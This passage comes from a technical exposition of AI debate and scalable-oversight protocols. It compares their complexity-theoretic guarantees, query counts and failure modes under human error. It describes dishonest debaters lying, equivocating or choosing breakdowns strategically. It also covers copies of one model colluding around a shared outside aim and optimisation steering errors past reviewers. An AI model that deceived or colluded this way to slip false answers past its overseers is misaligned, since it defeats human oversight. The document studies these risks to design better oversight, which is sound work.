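The judge reads less in the longer computation, but the honest debater would need about 40,000 years to complete it, even at a billion billion steps per second. This did not count against the protocol in 2018, because Irving and colleagues set no limit on the debaters' time.

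Sometimes the honest debater can find a shortcut. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2ⁿ. A states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and B says which. After n rounds one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 100, checking every number would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, but the best counting method known in 2018 takes roughly 2⁵⁰ operations, or about 10¹⁵, which a large computer can manage. But for n = 200, it needs about 10³⁰.

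In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the halving recursion but focused on polynomial T and counted the honest debater's work. They also counted questions to a person separately from the judge's other work. In the 2018 model, the judge's algorithm stands for the person, so a single count covers both.

The 2018 result extends the range of questions that a polynomial-time judge can settle. The 2023 theorems cover questions that such a judge could settle without debaters, and they reduce the number of human answers needed from as many as T to one. Without an oracle, a polynomial-time machine M decides only problems in P, which the 2018 judge could solve alone. With an oracle, a judge could still run M and ask a person to answer every oracle query.

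### Why an unlimited opponent gains nothing

In the quantified game, an opponent B′ with unlimited computing power can exploit an honest debater A with limited power. If the players alternate from the position with 40 variables left, B′ sets 20 of them and has 2²⁰ possible sequences of moves, about a million. A may need a different set of replies to each. Every time B′ sets a variable, A faces a formula it may never have evaluated, and B′ can look ahead and choose the values that leave A with the hardest one. If A then guesses wrong, it loses the debate even though it was right.

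In the 2023 protocols, the opponent's moves cannot create new work of this kind. When an honest A faces B′ in the halving protocol, B′ can choose which half to dispute in each round, but the midpoint of every possible stretch is on the one true run of M. A has already simulated that run or is simulating the relevant part of it. In the transcript protocol, B′ can only name one of T lines, all of which A has already computed.

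B only has to compare what a dishonest A′ states or writes with the true run of M, even though A′ may state any of at least 2ˢ configurations or write any of at least 2ᵀ transcripts. However long A′ spent designing a transcript, there are only T places where it can first differ from the true run.

An honest player of the quantified game would be equally safe if it could evaluate every position in advance and store the winning replies in a table. With 40 variables left, the table would need about a trillion entries, and with 100 it would be impossible to build. So the liar's power is harmless in the 2023 theorems because the honest debater can compute everything the liar could ask about.

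The protection also depends on M fixing how the work divides into steps. In other forms of recursive debate, the debater making a claim chooses how to break it into smaller claims. In their 2025 work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant vulnerability, because a dishonest debater can choose the breakdown strategically.

### Cross-examination and exponentially long solutions

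Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, to *NEXP*, which includes problems not known to be in PSPACE. NEXP is a larger-scale version of NP, in which solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

For example, take a logical formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables, made up of clauses such as "variable 5 is true, or variable 9 is false, or variable 12 is true". Nobody could write the formula out, but a short program can produce any clause from its number. A claims that some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The debate could go as follows:

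1. B names the number of a clause that A's assignment fails to satisfy.
2. The judge runs the short program to find the three variables in that clause.
3. The judge asks three separate copies of A for one value each, without telling them which clause is in dispute.
4. A wins if the three values satisfy the clause.

Suppose each copy of A′ answers by a fixed rule. Its answer can depend only on the variable it was asked about, so the possible answers together describe one assignment. If no assignment satisfies the formula, this one violates at least one clause, and B can name that clause. If a satisfying assignment exists, an honest A answers according to it and wins whatever clause B′ names.

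A′ might instead give different answers at random. Barnes and colleagues have the honest debater ask copies of A′ the same question several times and show the judge two contradictory answers. They assume the honest debater can predict how the copies will answer, because both debaters are copies of the same model.

In both this protocol and the transcript protocol, A is committed to one long object and B points to one error in it. The transcript has T entries, so A can send all of it and cannot change it afterwards. An assignment to 2¹⁰⁰ variables is far too long to send, so the copies commit A to it instead. The honest debaters' work is also far beyond any practical limit, since A has to know the value of every variable and B has to find a failed clause among as many as about 2³⁰⁰.

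Barnes and colleagues came to cross-examination through a practical problem. They had people debate physics questions, including one about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but for the water to spill over, the displacement of the ice and air together would have to increase, and it does not change. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the honest debater attacked. If a separate copy of the dishonest debater has to say at the start what "the iceberg" means, the honest debater knows which part to attack.

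The same problem arises for a machine whose configurations are too long to fit in the debate. A′ can give a vague description of the middle configuration, then fill in the details to suit whichever half B disputes. With cross-examination, B can ask a copy of A′ for any single bit of any configuration before the dispute begins, so the halving argument works again.

The copies may make training harder, though. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but has to give the same answers as its own copies, and all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium. The transcript protocol avoids this problem because it doesn't use copies.

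*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* presents its classifications as lower bounds, so debate with cross-examination may be able to decide problems outside NEXP. Swapping the debaters' roles gives a protocol for *coNEXP*, the problems for which a "no" answer has an exponentially long proof. Debate with cross-examination therefore decides exactly NEXP only if NEXP and coNEXP are the same.

### Counting the bits that the judge reads

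A judge who runs in polynomial time may still have a lot to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the unlimited debaters of 2018 but count every bit of the input and the debate that the judge reads. Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

Here DQC(f) is again the debate query complexity of f, and *PSPACE/poly* is PSPACE where the machine also receives an advice string. The string has length polynomial in the input length n and is the same for all inputs of that length. The advice is necessary because DQC allows different rules for each input length, and no single program has to generate them all.

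To show that O(log n) bits are enough, the proof uses what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the cross-examination lemma. Suppose f already has a debate, and a circuit with m gates can compute the judge's verdict from the input and the messages. Then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ m + 3.

The debaters first hold the original debate, but the judge does not read it. Alice again argues that f(x) = 0. She then writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit, and Bob may name one gate, as in Theorem 6. If an input to that gate comes from x or the original debate, the judge looks it up there. If the original verdict would have been 1, Alice must either write a wrong gate value or admit that the output is 1, and Bob can point to either.

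Suppose a circuit with 2²⁰ gates can compute the judge's decision in the debate about a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The judge then reads 23 bits instead of 10,000 symbols. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, so m is polynomial in n and log₂ m is O(log n). Applying the lemma a second time does not help, because the new judge might have to look at any of the m gates, so a circuit for it would generally be about as large as the old one.

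For the other direction, suppose the judge reads at most a·log₂ n bits, for some constant a. Then across all possible debates, the judge looks at fewer than nᵃ different places. The debaters can skip any round the judge never looks at, because the honest debater can imagine some reply from the opponent and continue as if it had received it. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and a table of polynomial size can list everything the judge might do. This table serves as the advice, so f is in PSPACE/poly.

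As before, if f depends on all n input bits, a deterministic judge must read more than log₂ n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this bound to judges who make random choices, who must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits to keep the chance of error to at most 1/3. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is about 17 bits.

For each pair of inputs that differ in one bit and have different answers, the proof constructs a record that could come from a debate on either input. In it, Alice plays as she honestly would on the input whose answer is 0, and Bob plays as he honestly would on the input whose answer is 1. A judge who doesn't read the differing bit can't tell the two inputs apart, so it gives both the same answer and is wrong about one. Across all possible runs, a deterministic judge who reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits per run can reach fewer than n/8 of the input bits. It therefore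 errs on one of the two inputs in at least 7/8 of the pairs, which gives an error rate of at least 7/16. Choosing at random among such judges cannot lower the average error rate below 7/16.

These bounds are consistent with the 2023 theorems, in which the judge asks a person at most one question, because the bounds count bits and the theorems count questions. In a contract with 4,096 clauses, B needs 12 bits to say which clause to check, and the judge asks a person one question about it. With twice as many clauses, B needs 13 bits and the judge still asks one question. The judge must also read the clause, which may be thousands of bits long. All of those bits count towards DQC, but together they count as only one oracle query.

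Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved earlier, according to Drucker, that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which a judge who makes random choices reads only a constant number of bits of the debate. Reading the input does not count toward this number, so the logarithmic lower bound does not apply. The judge picks the places to check at random instead of reading a number that Bob sends. The verdict is less certain, since a single check may miss a false claim with some constant probability below one.

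### The protocols compared

The table lists what each protocol can decide and which computing resources its theorem accounts for. "No limit" means that the theorem does not bound how much computation the honest debater needs.

| Protocol | Problems decided | Honest debater's cost | Judge's cost | What the theorem counts | Where recursion enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantified game | PSPACE | No limit | Polynomial time | Judge's time | The players set one variable at a time |
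| Halving, exponential T | PSPACE | About T steps, so exponential | O(S log T) time | In 2018, only the judge's time | log T halvings |
| Halving, polynomial T | Whatever M decides in T steps with an oracle | O(T log T) time | O(S log T) time and at most one question | Both sides' time and questions to a person | log T halvings |
| Transcript protocol, polynomial T | Whatever M decides in T steps with an oracle | O(T log T) time | O(l log T) time and at most one question | Both sides' time and questions to a person | Nowhere |
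| Cross-examination of copies | At least NEXP and coNEXP | No limit | Polynomial time | Judge's time | Nowhere, if B names the failed clause |
| Debate query complexity | PSPACE/poly | No limit | O(log n) bits | Bits read from the input and the debate | In the original debate, before Alice writes out the judge's circuit |
| Random checks of the debate | PSPACE | No limit | Polynomial time and O(1) bits of the debate | Bits read from the debate only | In the original debate |

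## Why a black-box judgement calls for two rival debaters

In each protocol so far, the judge finds the error because an honest rival points to it. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s how to do without the rival. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single *prover*, an untrusted party with unlimited computing power, can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE and has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. This result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. For problems in NP, the *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") shows that a prover can encode a solution so that three random bits of the encoding give the judge real evidence about whether the solution is correct.

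Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both of these theorems are false once a computation can query a black box. If they held for tasks that depend on human judgement, a second debater would only add work.

### Turning a computation into arithmetic

The classical proofs rewrite the computation as a polynomial. Take a contract with four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and suppose that a clause is sound exactly when at least one of its two bits is 1. The prover claims that three clauses are sound. The judge replaces the rule "x₁ or x₂" with

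p(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂,

which gives the same answers as the rule when both variables are 0 or 1. Unlike the rule, p also has a value at other numbers. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, which makes the numbers a *finite field*. The check has three steps:

1. The prover sends g(x₁) = x₁ + 1, which should equal p(x₁, 0) + p(x₁, 1). The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
2. The judge picks a random value for x₁, say 5. The prover sends h(x₂) = 5 − 4x₂, which should equal p(5, x₂). The judge checks that h(0) + h(1) = g(5) = 6.
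3. The judge picks a random value for x₂, say 7, computes p(5, 7) = −23 without help, and checks that h(7) is the same.

A prover who claims four sound clauses must send a false g, because the true one adds up to 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false g matches the true one for at most one of the 101 values the judge might pick. For any other value, the prover must defend a false number in the next step, and the judge's own calculation exposes it at the end. Over the two rounds, the false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/101, and a larger prime can make that arbitrarily small. With 100 bits instead of two, the judge could check a count over 2¹⁰⁰ cases in 100 rounds.

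If a human reviewer O decides which clauses are sound, instead of the rule, the prover can still compute its messages. But in step 3 the judge needs the value at (5, 7), so it would have to ask the reviewer whether clause (5, 7) is sound, and the contract has no such clause.

We can invent a value for it. Exactly one polynomial agrees with O on the four real clauses and has degree at most one in each variable. At (5, 7) it equals

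24·O(00) − 28·O(01) − 30·O(10) + 35·O(11).

With the answers 0, 1, 1, 1, the formula gives −23, as before. But it contains every answer, so the judge would have to ask about every clause to compute the value. If the prover reported the value instead, the judge would be trusting the party it is supposed to check.

A theorem *relativises* if it still holds when all parties can query an arbitrary oracle. In 1994, Chang and colleagues proved that IP = PSPACE fails for almost every *random oracle*, a function whose answers are independent coin tosses. In the same year, Fortnow constructed an oracle for which, given any fixed power of n, some NP problem has no proof that a judge can check by reading only that much. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) summarises both results, but prints the first with IP and PSPACE swapped.

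The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Chen and colleagues, thinks an interactive proof must relativise to matter for AI safety. This is a rule of thumb for human judges. If an ordinary program can do the judging, as with a mathematical proof checker, the judgement is not a black box and the polynomial methods work.

### Why the debate proofs survive

In the proof that debate decides PSPACE, the players choose bits, and at the end the judge evaluates one condition on them. Any query to O in that condition is about an ordinary string, so the proof works for any oracle.

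The 2023 proofs use the oracle O in only two places: the honest debater runs M, and the judge carries out one step of M. With one honest debater, the disputed step starts from true data, so any question put to a person is a query that M itself makes. The rest of the proof finds the first difference between two records. Records that end differently must have one whatever O is, so the proof works the same whether O's answers come from lawyers or a thermometer.

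A second debater also helps the judge when there is no black box. For a run of T steps with S symbols of memory, the best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues knew of, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, takes the judge about S² time, multiplied by some power of log T. The halving protocol takes O(S log T). With S = 10,000, S² is 100 million, so for a run of a million steps the judge would finish sooner by running M directly. In 2023 it was not known whether a single-prover protocol could reduce the judge's time to roughly S. The single-prover protocol also builds on the PCP theorem, so it does not extend to computations that include human judgements.

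### One false answer in a million

Suppose M asks a reviewer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000,000 records and outputs 1 if the number of yes answers is even. Changing any one answer changes the output. The true number of yes answers is odd, but A′ sends a list of all the answers with one falsified to make the number even.

A judge without a rival debater can add up the list and check some entries at random. Checking k different entries finds the false one with probability k/1,000,000, so to find it with probability 2/3, the judge has to ask people about 666,667 records. An honest B names the false entry, so the judge asks only one question.

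A cleverer conversation with A′ would not greatly reduce the number of oracle queries the judge has to make. Barbara and colleagues prove that some computations with t steps and access to a random oracle have no single-prover protocol in which the number of queries the judge makes grows more slowly than t. This holds however many rounds the conversation has, and even if the protocol only has to withstand cheating provers with limited computing power.

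The records example shows the idea of the proof. A′ picks one record at random, pretends that the reviewer's answer there is the opposite of the real one, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. With that answer flipped, the total is even, so an honest prover would convince the judge, and A′ sends the same messages. The judge can detect the pretense only by asking about the flipped record, and the chance that k questions include it is at most k/1,000,000.

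So a judge who always accepts true claims, whatever the reviewer's answers are, accepts this kind of false claim with probability at least 1 − k/1,000,000 on average. Lowering that probability to 1/3 takes at least 666,667 questions, the same number as random spot checks need, so a judge with a single prover can't do better than spot checks in this example. Limiting the cheater's computing power doesn't help because A′ does no more computation than an honest prover.

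The argument fails when B takes part, because A′ can imitate an honest A but can't control B's messages. In the real world, B works from the true answers and identifies the record that A′ lied about.

Unlike coin tosses, people's answers are partly predictable. A reviewer who rejects one late-payment clause will probably reject a similar one, and a single-prover protocol might be able to exploit such regularities. The impossibility result rules out only a single-prover protocol that works for every oracle. Theorem 5.3 provides a protocol with two debaters that works for every oracle.

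### Trusting one of the debaters

Debate needs only a single query, but it requires one of the debaters to be honest. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes that the two models have the right incentives to debate, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. The last assumption worries them most, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in a given setting. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add that debate in effect puts one of the powerful models on the judge's side, although oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is trustworthy.

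Part of this objection does not apply to the 2023 theorems. The honest debater only has to be able to run M and predict the reviewer's answers, however capable its opponent is. Once the parties have agreed on M, refuting a lie is provably easy.

Proponents of debate reply that nobody has to find a truthful model beforehand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the zero-sum payoff favours the side with the correct answer, so training on it should push B towards pointing out errors.

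Training is supposed to produce honesty. The payoff argument is sound within the game, but it covers only the incentives the game creates. Two copies of one model might share an aim outside the game and both advance it by letting a false answer through. A model that has learned to pursue such an aim may accept a lower score to do so. The critics are right that the theorems do not protect against this.

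### Computations that one prover can handle

Chen and colleagues looked for tasks where the judge can do without the assumption. Their first class consists of *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. (If an altered answer leads M to ask different questions later, those count as altered only if their answers are wrong too.)

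For example, suppose M reports whether most of 1,000,000 survey answers are yes, and only 400,000 are. To claim a majority, a dishonest prover has to falsify just over 100,000 answers, about 10% of the total. A judge who checks 11 answers at random has about a 69% chance of finding a false one. With the even-or-odd question, the judge needed 666,667 checks for roughly the same chance.

In a longer computation, the judge also has to know that the prover fixed its answers before seeing which ones the judge would check, and that those answers really lead to the claimed output. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols handles both with cryptography:

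1. The prover runs the computation and sends a hash that commits it to the full list of questions and answers.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation accepts if it uses the answers on the list. The answers are now ordinary data, so there is no black box in this step and the classical methods apply.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, the prover reveals them, and people answer those questions.

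For ε = 1%, people answer 200 questions. If more than 1% of the listed answers are false, the judge misses all the false ones with probability at most 13.5%. The hash and the short proof are secure only against provers with limited computing power. Another version needs no cryptography and is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but the judge's running time grows with the size of the computation. This second version takes on the order of 1/ε queries if M fixes all its questions in advance, and about d/ε if M asks them in d stages that depend on earlier answers.

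The robustness requirement excludes the contract example that motivated this line of work. If a million clauses all have to be sound and one is bad, a single false answer changes the verdict, so 1/ε is at least a million and the judge saves no work. Chen and colleagues argue that an output that depends on one fallible human answer means little anyway, and suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority. This protects against accidental mistakes but not against a prover who chooses where to lie. With five reviewers per clause, the prover has to falsify three answers out of five million, a smaller fraction than one in a million.

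The second class restricts the oracle, which must be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all of M's oracle queries and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. If every answer is right, F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z. The judge checks this equation at a random point u, using one oracle query. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few of the points in a large field, so a false F almost certainly fails the check.

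But G(u), like "clause (5, 7)", is usually not a query that M makes. An operator can extend a database to such points by computing over all its entries, so this protocol may be useful for checking answers against a fixed dataset, but a lawyer can't extend their judgement in the same way.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan, Kalai, Ron Rothblum and Zoe Xi (October 2026) kept the robustness condition but removed the cryptography. Their judge controls the computer that runs the prover. The judge saves the prover's state after the prover has fixed its list of answers, and restores that state before each question about the list. The prover doesn't remember the earlier questions, so it cannot tailor one reply to another. Cross-examination with separate copies of a debater also relies on preventing this tailoring.

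After a one-time preparation for each circuit, the judge's running time is nearly linear in the length of the input and output, plus a term of about 1/ε. The judge makes O(1/ε) oracle queries, and an honest prover needs time linear in the size of the computation. The basic version uses 180 queries when ε = 1%, and a cheating prover, even with unlimited computing power, succeeds with probability at most 1/3. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes where the judge does not rewind them, such as on another server.

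Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The oracle was a small classifier that uses only six pixels of an image and identifies the right digit 59.4% of the time. Each circuit ran the classifier on between 256 and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) random choices of six pixels, checked each time whether the result was a particular digit, and output the majority answer. The median number of oracle queries was between 74 and 80 at every circuit size, and the chance of accepting a wrong output was about one in a trillion. Running the largest circuit directly takes 840,000 times as many queries. The prover took about 59 times as long as running the circuit directly.

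The number of queries stayed flat because robustness also stayed flat, with a median ε of 0.30 to 0.32. The experimenters picked 50 images on which the smallest circuit was fairly robust, so the test measures how many queries the protocol needs but doesn't show how many useful tasks are robust enough for it. They also note that for a plain majority vote, the judge could have sampled about as many views without a prover. A prover becomes necessary when the circuit processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions.

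| Protocol | Condition on the AI systems | Condition on the task | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript protocol (Theorem 5.3) | One of two debaters is honest and can run M | None | At most 1 |
| Chen and colleagues, no cryptography | None | ε-robust | About 1/ε, or d/ε with d stages |
| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | Prover has limited computing power | ε-robust | O(1/ε) |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | Prover has limited computing power | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial that can answer at any field point | 1 |
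| Guan and colleagues | Judge can rewind everything the prover remembers | ε-robust on the given input | O(1/ε) |

The single-prover protocols also leave a small chance of error, while the protocol in Theorem 5.3 leaves none. In the example of the million records, changing one answer switches the result between even and odd, so the robust protocols would need about as many queries as M makes. The low-degree protocol would need a person to answer a question about a record that does not exist.

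## What the theorems require of human judgement and of predictions of it

Theorem 5.3 places no condition on the task, but applying it to people requires three premises: the debaters can predict people's answers exactly, the same question always gets the same answer, and those answers are right. The proof doesn't depend on the last premise, but without it the winning side may be defending something false.

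### When people are wrong

Suppose the reviewer of the eight-clause contract misses the flaw in clause 6 and would call it sound. M then counts eight sound clauses, so M(x) = 1. A is now the honest debater by the theorem's definitions, and completeness guarantees that A wins. B may understand exactly what is wrong with clause 6, but if B names it, the judge asks the reviewer, who says the clause is sound, and B loses.

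With M and x fixed, the debate returns what M would return if people answered all of its questions, mistakes included. People answer only one question in the debate, but a debater picks it, so the risk of a wrong result is the same as if they answered them all. Suppose people misjudge 1% of clauses, independently, and a contract has 40 clauses, all sound. M accepts the contract only if people would judge every clause correctly, which has probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. In the other 33% of cases, B can win by naming a sound clause that people would reject.

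Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the judge's oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, partly because developers often replace people with a model trained on a limited sample of human judgements. They leave open whether debate still works when the oracle answers some questions wrongly, where those questions are either an arbitrary set of limited size or a random set.

Mistakes matter more when A may choose a witness. Suppose no acceptable contract exists, but people would overlook every flaw in one out of 1,000 flawed drafts. If A writes 5,000 independent drafts and predicts the reviewers' answers to each, it finds such a draft with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, without asking anyone. M accepts that draft, so x is a yes-instance by the definition of NPᴼ, and B has no error to point to. The risk grows as A gets better at searching, because A needs only one misjudged draft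 anywhere within its reach, whereas with a fixed contract people would have to misjudge that particular contract.

A doesn't have to intend any of this, since training rewards whichever drafts win. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

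### A protocol for mistakes in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, says that M must cope with human error, and calls this a lot to ask. The theorems carry M's verdict over to the debate, so M has to be safe when real people answer its questions. If their answers are noisy, M must ask enough questions. If people are systematically wrong about one kind of question, M must reach its verdict through other questions.

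Irving therefore considers a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, now also chooses a method for marking at most a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever the judge would ask a person a marked question, Bob may answer it himself instead. If Alice still wins, no set of human mistakes that small can explain her victory. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have to be efficient.

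Bob's marking rule would be too large to write down, so Irving proposes storing it in a saved copy of Bob. The developers make the copy after the topic of the debate is known, and ask it about each question afresh. They also test it on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

The protection depends heavily on whether μ describes the questions that people normally get or the questions that trained debaters send them. If people are wrong about 0.1% of normal questions, debaters might still steer nearly every debate into that 0.1%. Developers can observe which questions the debaters send, but they can't learn from this how many of the answers are wrong.

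A commenter on the post gave an example where the rule is too harsh. An oracle that knows whether any given program ever halts replaces the person, and Alice and Bob debate one program. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob can mark them all. Likewise, if μ covers everything people might be asked, Bob can mark all 40 clauses of a sound contract. If μ covers only these 40 clauses and ε is 1%, Bob can't mark any. But then the assumption is that people make no mistakes about this contract, which is what was in doubt.

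Another comment asked how to measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare against. One reply suggested using larger and more expert teams with more time, which gives some information if μ is known. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. This finds the most protection the system can have while still doing useful work, which may be less than people's error rate requires. *Can we trust the judge* suggests modelling judges with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people can tell two cases apart from how readily they say yes.

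Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to cancel out over training, so their safety case needs limits only on systematic errors. One limit is on how far human answers depart from reality, and the other is on how far the models that simulate human judges depart from those answers. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low systematic error would have to be, and they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. The July 2026 revision of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

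### When debaters mispredict the answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that assuming the models can predict human answers perfectly may overestimate their abilities. They ask whether an approximately correct oracle O′ would be enough for the debaters, and leave the question open.

In the transcript protocol, a single mispredicted judgement can make A lose even when its final answer is right. Suppose M asks people whether each of 1,000 studies is sound and accepts if more than half are. People would approve 600, so A is right to claim that M accepts. If A mispredicts each answer independently with probability 0.1%, its transcript is free of errors with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 studies, the probability falls to 0.0045%, about one in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of an error-free transcript of 10,000 judgements, A would need an error rate of at most about one in a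 million.

A single mistake can lose A the debate even when its verdict is correct. For example, if A counts 601 sound studies instead of 600, an opponent who knows what people would say can identify the incorrect entry and win.

B, by contrast, names only one entry and can choose the one it is surest of. Suppose people would approve only 400 of the 1,000 studies. To claim a majority, A′ has to falsify at least 101 answers or miscount, and B can catch a miscount without predicting anyone's answer. If A′ falsifies 101 answers and B also mispredicts 0.1% of answers, they disagree on roughly 101 false entries and one true one. Even if B picks one of these disagreements at random, it wins about 99% of the time.

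For a contract in which every clause must be sound, the advantage is reversed. An honest A doesn't need to predict anything, because it can win only by answering yes for every clause, and those answers are correct whenever A's side is. B has to find the one bad clause. In a contract of 1,000 clauses, B's predictions will also wrongly mark about one sound clause as bad on average, and B can't tell which of its objections is correct. If B picks one of them at random, it wins about 63% of the time. If B follows the strategy in the proof and names the first disagreement, it wins only 37% of the time when the bad clause comes last.

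| Rule that M applies | Number of answers | Honest A wins | Honest B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half must be yes | 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| More than half must be yes | 10,000 | 0.0045% | 99% |
| All must be yes | 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| All must be yes | 10,000 | 100% | 10% |

In the table, the honest debater is assumed to mispredict 0.1% of answers and the opponent none, and B is assumed to pick at random among its disagreements. In the majority rows, 60% of the true answers are yes when A is right and 40% when B is right. In the other rows, one clause is bad when B is right. The contract example uses the rule that every clause must be sound, and under that rule the mispredictions let bad contracts through.

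Real debaters may do better than this if they know which of their predictions are unreliable. They may do worse if their errors are correlated, because the calculation treats them as independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of different people. If A and B are copies of one model and both wrongly predict that people would approve clause 6, B raises no objection and the judge never asks about it.

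Two later protocols require less of B. In prover-estimator debate, B gives probabilities instead of definite answers. In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026, B picks one of A's answers at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so it doesn't need to know whether any of them are right. If A claims that two-thirds of the studies support a conclusion when at most half do, at least a quarter of the studies it counts as support are false entries. Each debate therefore catches A with probability at least 1/4, and 17 debates catch it with probability above 99%. Both protocols work only for arguments that don't depend on a few answers. In both, the honest A still has to know the correct answers, although prover-estimator debate allows it to fail on a small fraction of inputs.

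### When people disagree

Suppose that 98% of reviewers would approve each of a contract's 40 clauses, and that a randomly chosen reviewer answers each question. A full run of M accepts the contract with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. In the debate, if A writes yes for every clause and B′ challenges one of them, the judge asks one reviewer and A wins 98% of the time. The debate therefore doesn't reproduce M's behaviour, and M itself no longer has a single correct output.

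A debater can also look for the question on which reviewers disagree most. If they are evenly split on some clause, a single query about it returns either answer with probability one half, whatever A wrote.

One repair is to define O(z) as the answer that most reviewers would give. This oracle is deterministic, so Theorem 5.3 applies again, but answering a single query now takes many people. If 70% of reviewers would say yes, a panel of 25 has a yes majority about 98% of the time. If only 51% would say yes, reaching the same confidence takes about 10,000 people.

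The probabilistic theorem, Theorem 6.2, models the disagreement by giving each query an independent random answer, as if from a randomly chosen person. At every step, A states the probability that the next entry is 1, and the debaters fill it in by tossing a shared coin with that probability. B may stop the debate at any step. The judge then asks many people the question and rules for A if the share of yes answers is close enough to the probability A stated. In the caffeine review, A might say that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in some study, and B could challenge that figure.

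This handles random disagreement but not shared mistakes. If 90% of people are wrong about a clause, A has to state that 90%. A 70 to 30 split also doesn't show whether people hold different views or don't know the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future models should distinguish the two.

### Why the deterministic theorem is not a special case

A deterministic oracle is a random one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so Theorem 6.2 applies to it. But Theorem 6.2 gives a much weaker guarantee than Theorem 5.3, because the number of queries depends on how sensitive M is to small changes in people's answers.

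Definition 6.1 measures this sensitivity by a number K. M is *K-Lipschitz* if shifting the probability of every answer by at most δ always changes the probability that M accepts by less than Kδ. Suppose M accepts only when all T answers are yes, and every answer is certain to be yes. If each probability drops to 1 − δ, M accepts with probability (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is about 1 − Tδ for small δ, so K has to be about T. With T = 1,000 and δ = 0.0001, the chance of acceptance falls by 9.5 percentage points, about 950 times δ. Li and colleagues use a related measure, which equals T for this rule. For a majority vote in which two-thirds say yes, their measure is 4, however many people vote.

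The sensitivity matters because A′ can lie a little at every step. Suppose each of 1,000 clauses has a 99.89% chance of approval. M then accepts with probability 33%, and B is right. If A′ states 99.96% for every clause, the implied chance of acceptance rises to 67%, though each statement is off by only 0.07 percentage points. To catch such lies, the judge has to measure a probability to within about 1/K, which in general takes on the order of K² answers. If the oracle is deterministic and the transcript consists of definite answers, each entry is either right or wrong, and the judge can check it with one query.

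Definition 6.1 compares O with all nearby random oracles, even when O is deterministic. If it compared O only with other deterministic oracles, every machine would satisfy it for any K above 1, because two different deterministic oracles differ by 1 on some question.

| | Theorem 5.3 | Theorem 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a repeated question | Always the same | Random, with fixed probabilities |
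| Condition on M | None | K-Lipschitz |
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Judge's oracle queries | At most 1 | O(K²) |
| The correct side wins | Always | With probability at least 3/5 |
| Queries if all T answers must be yes | At most 1 | O(T²) |

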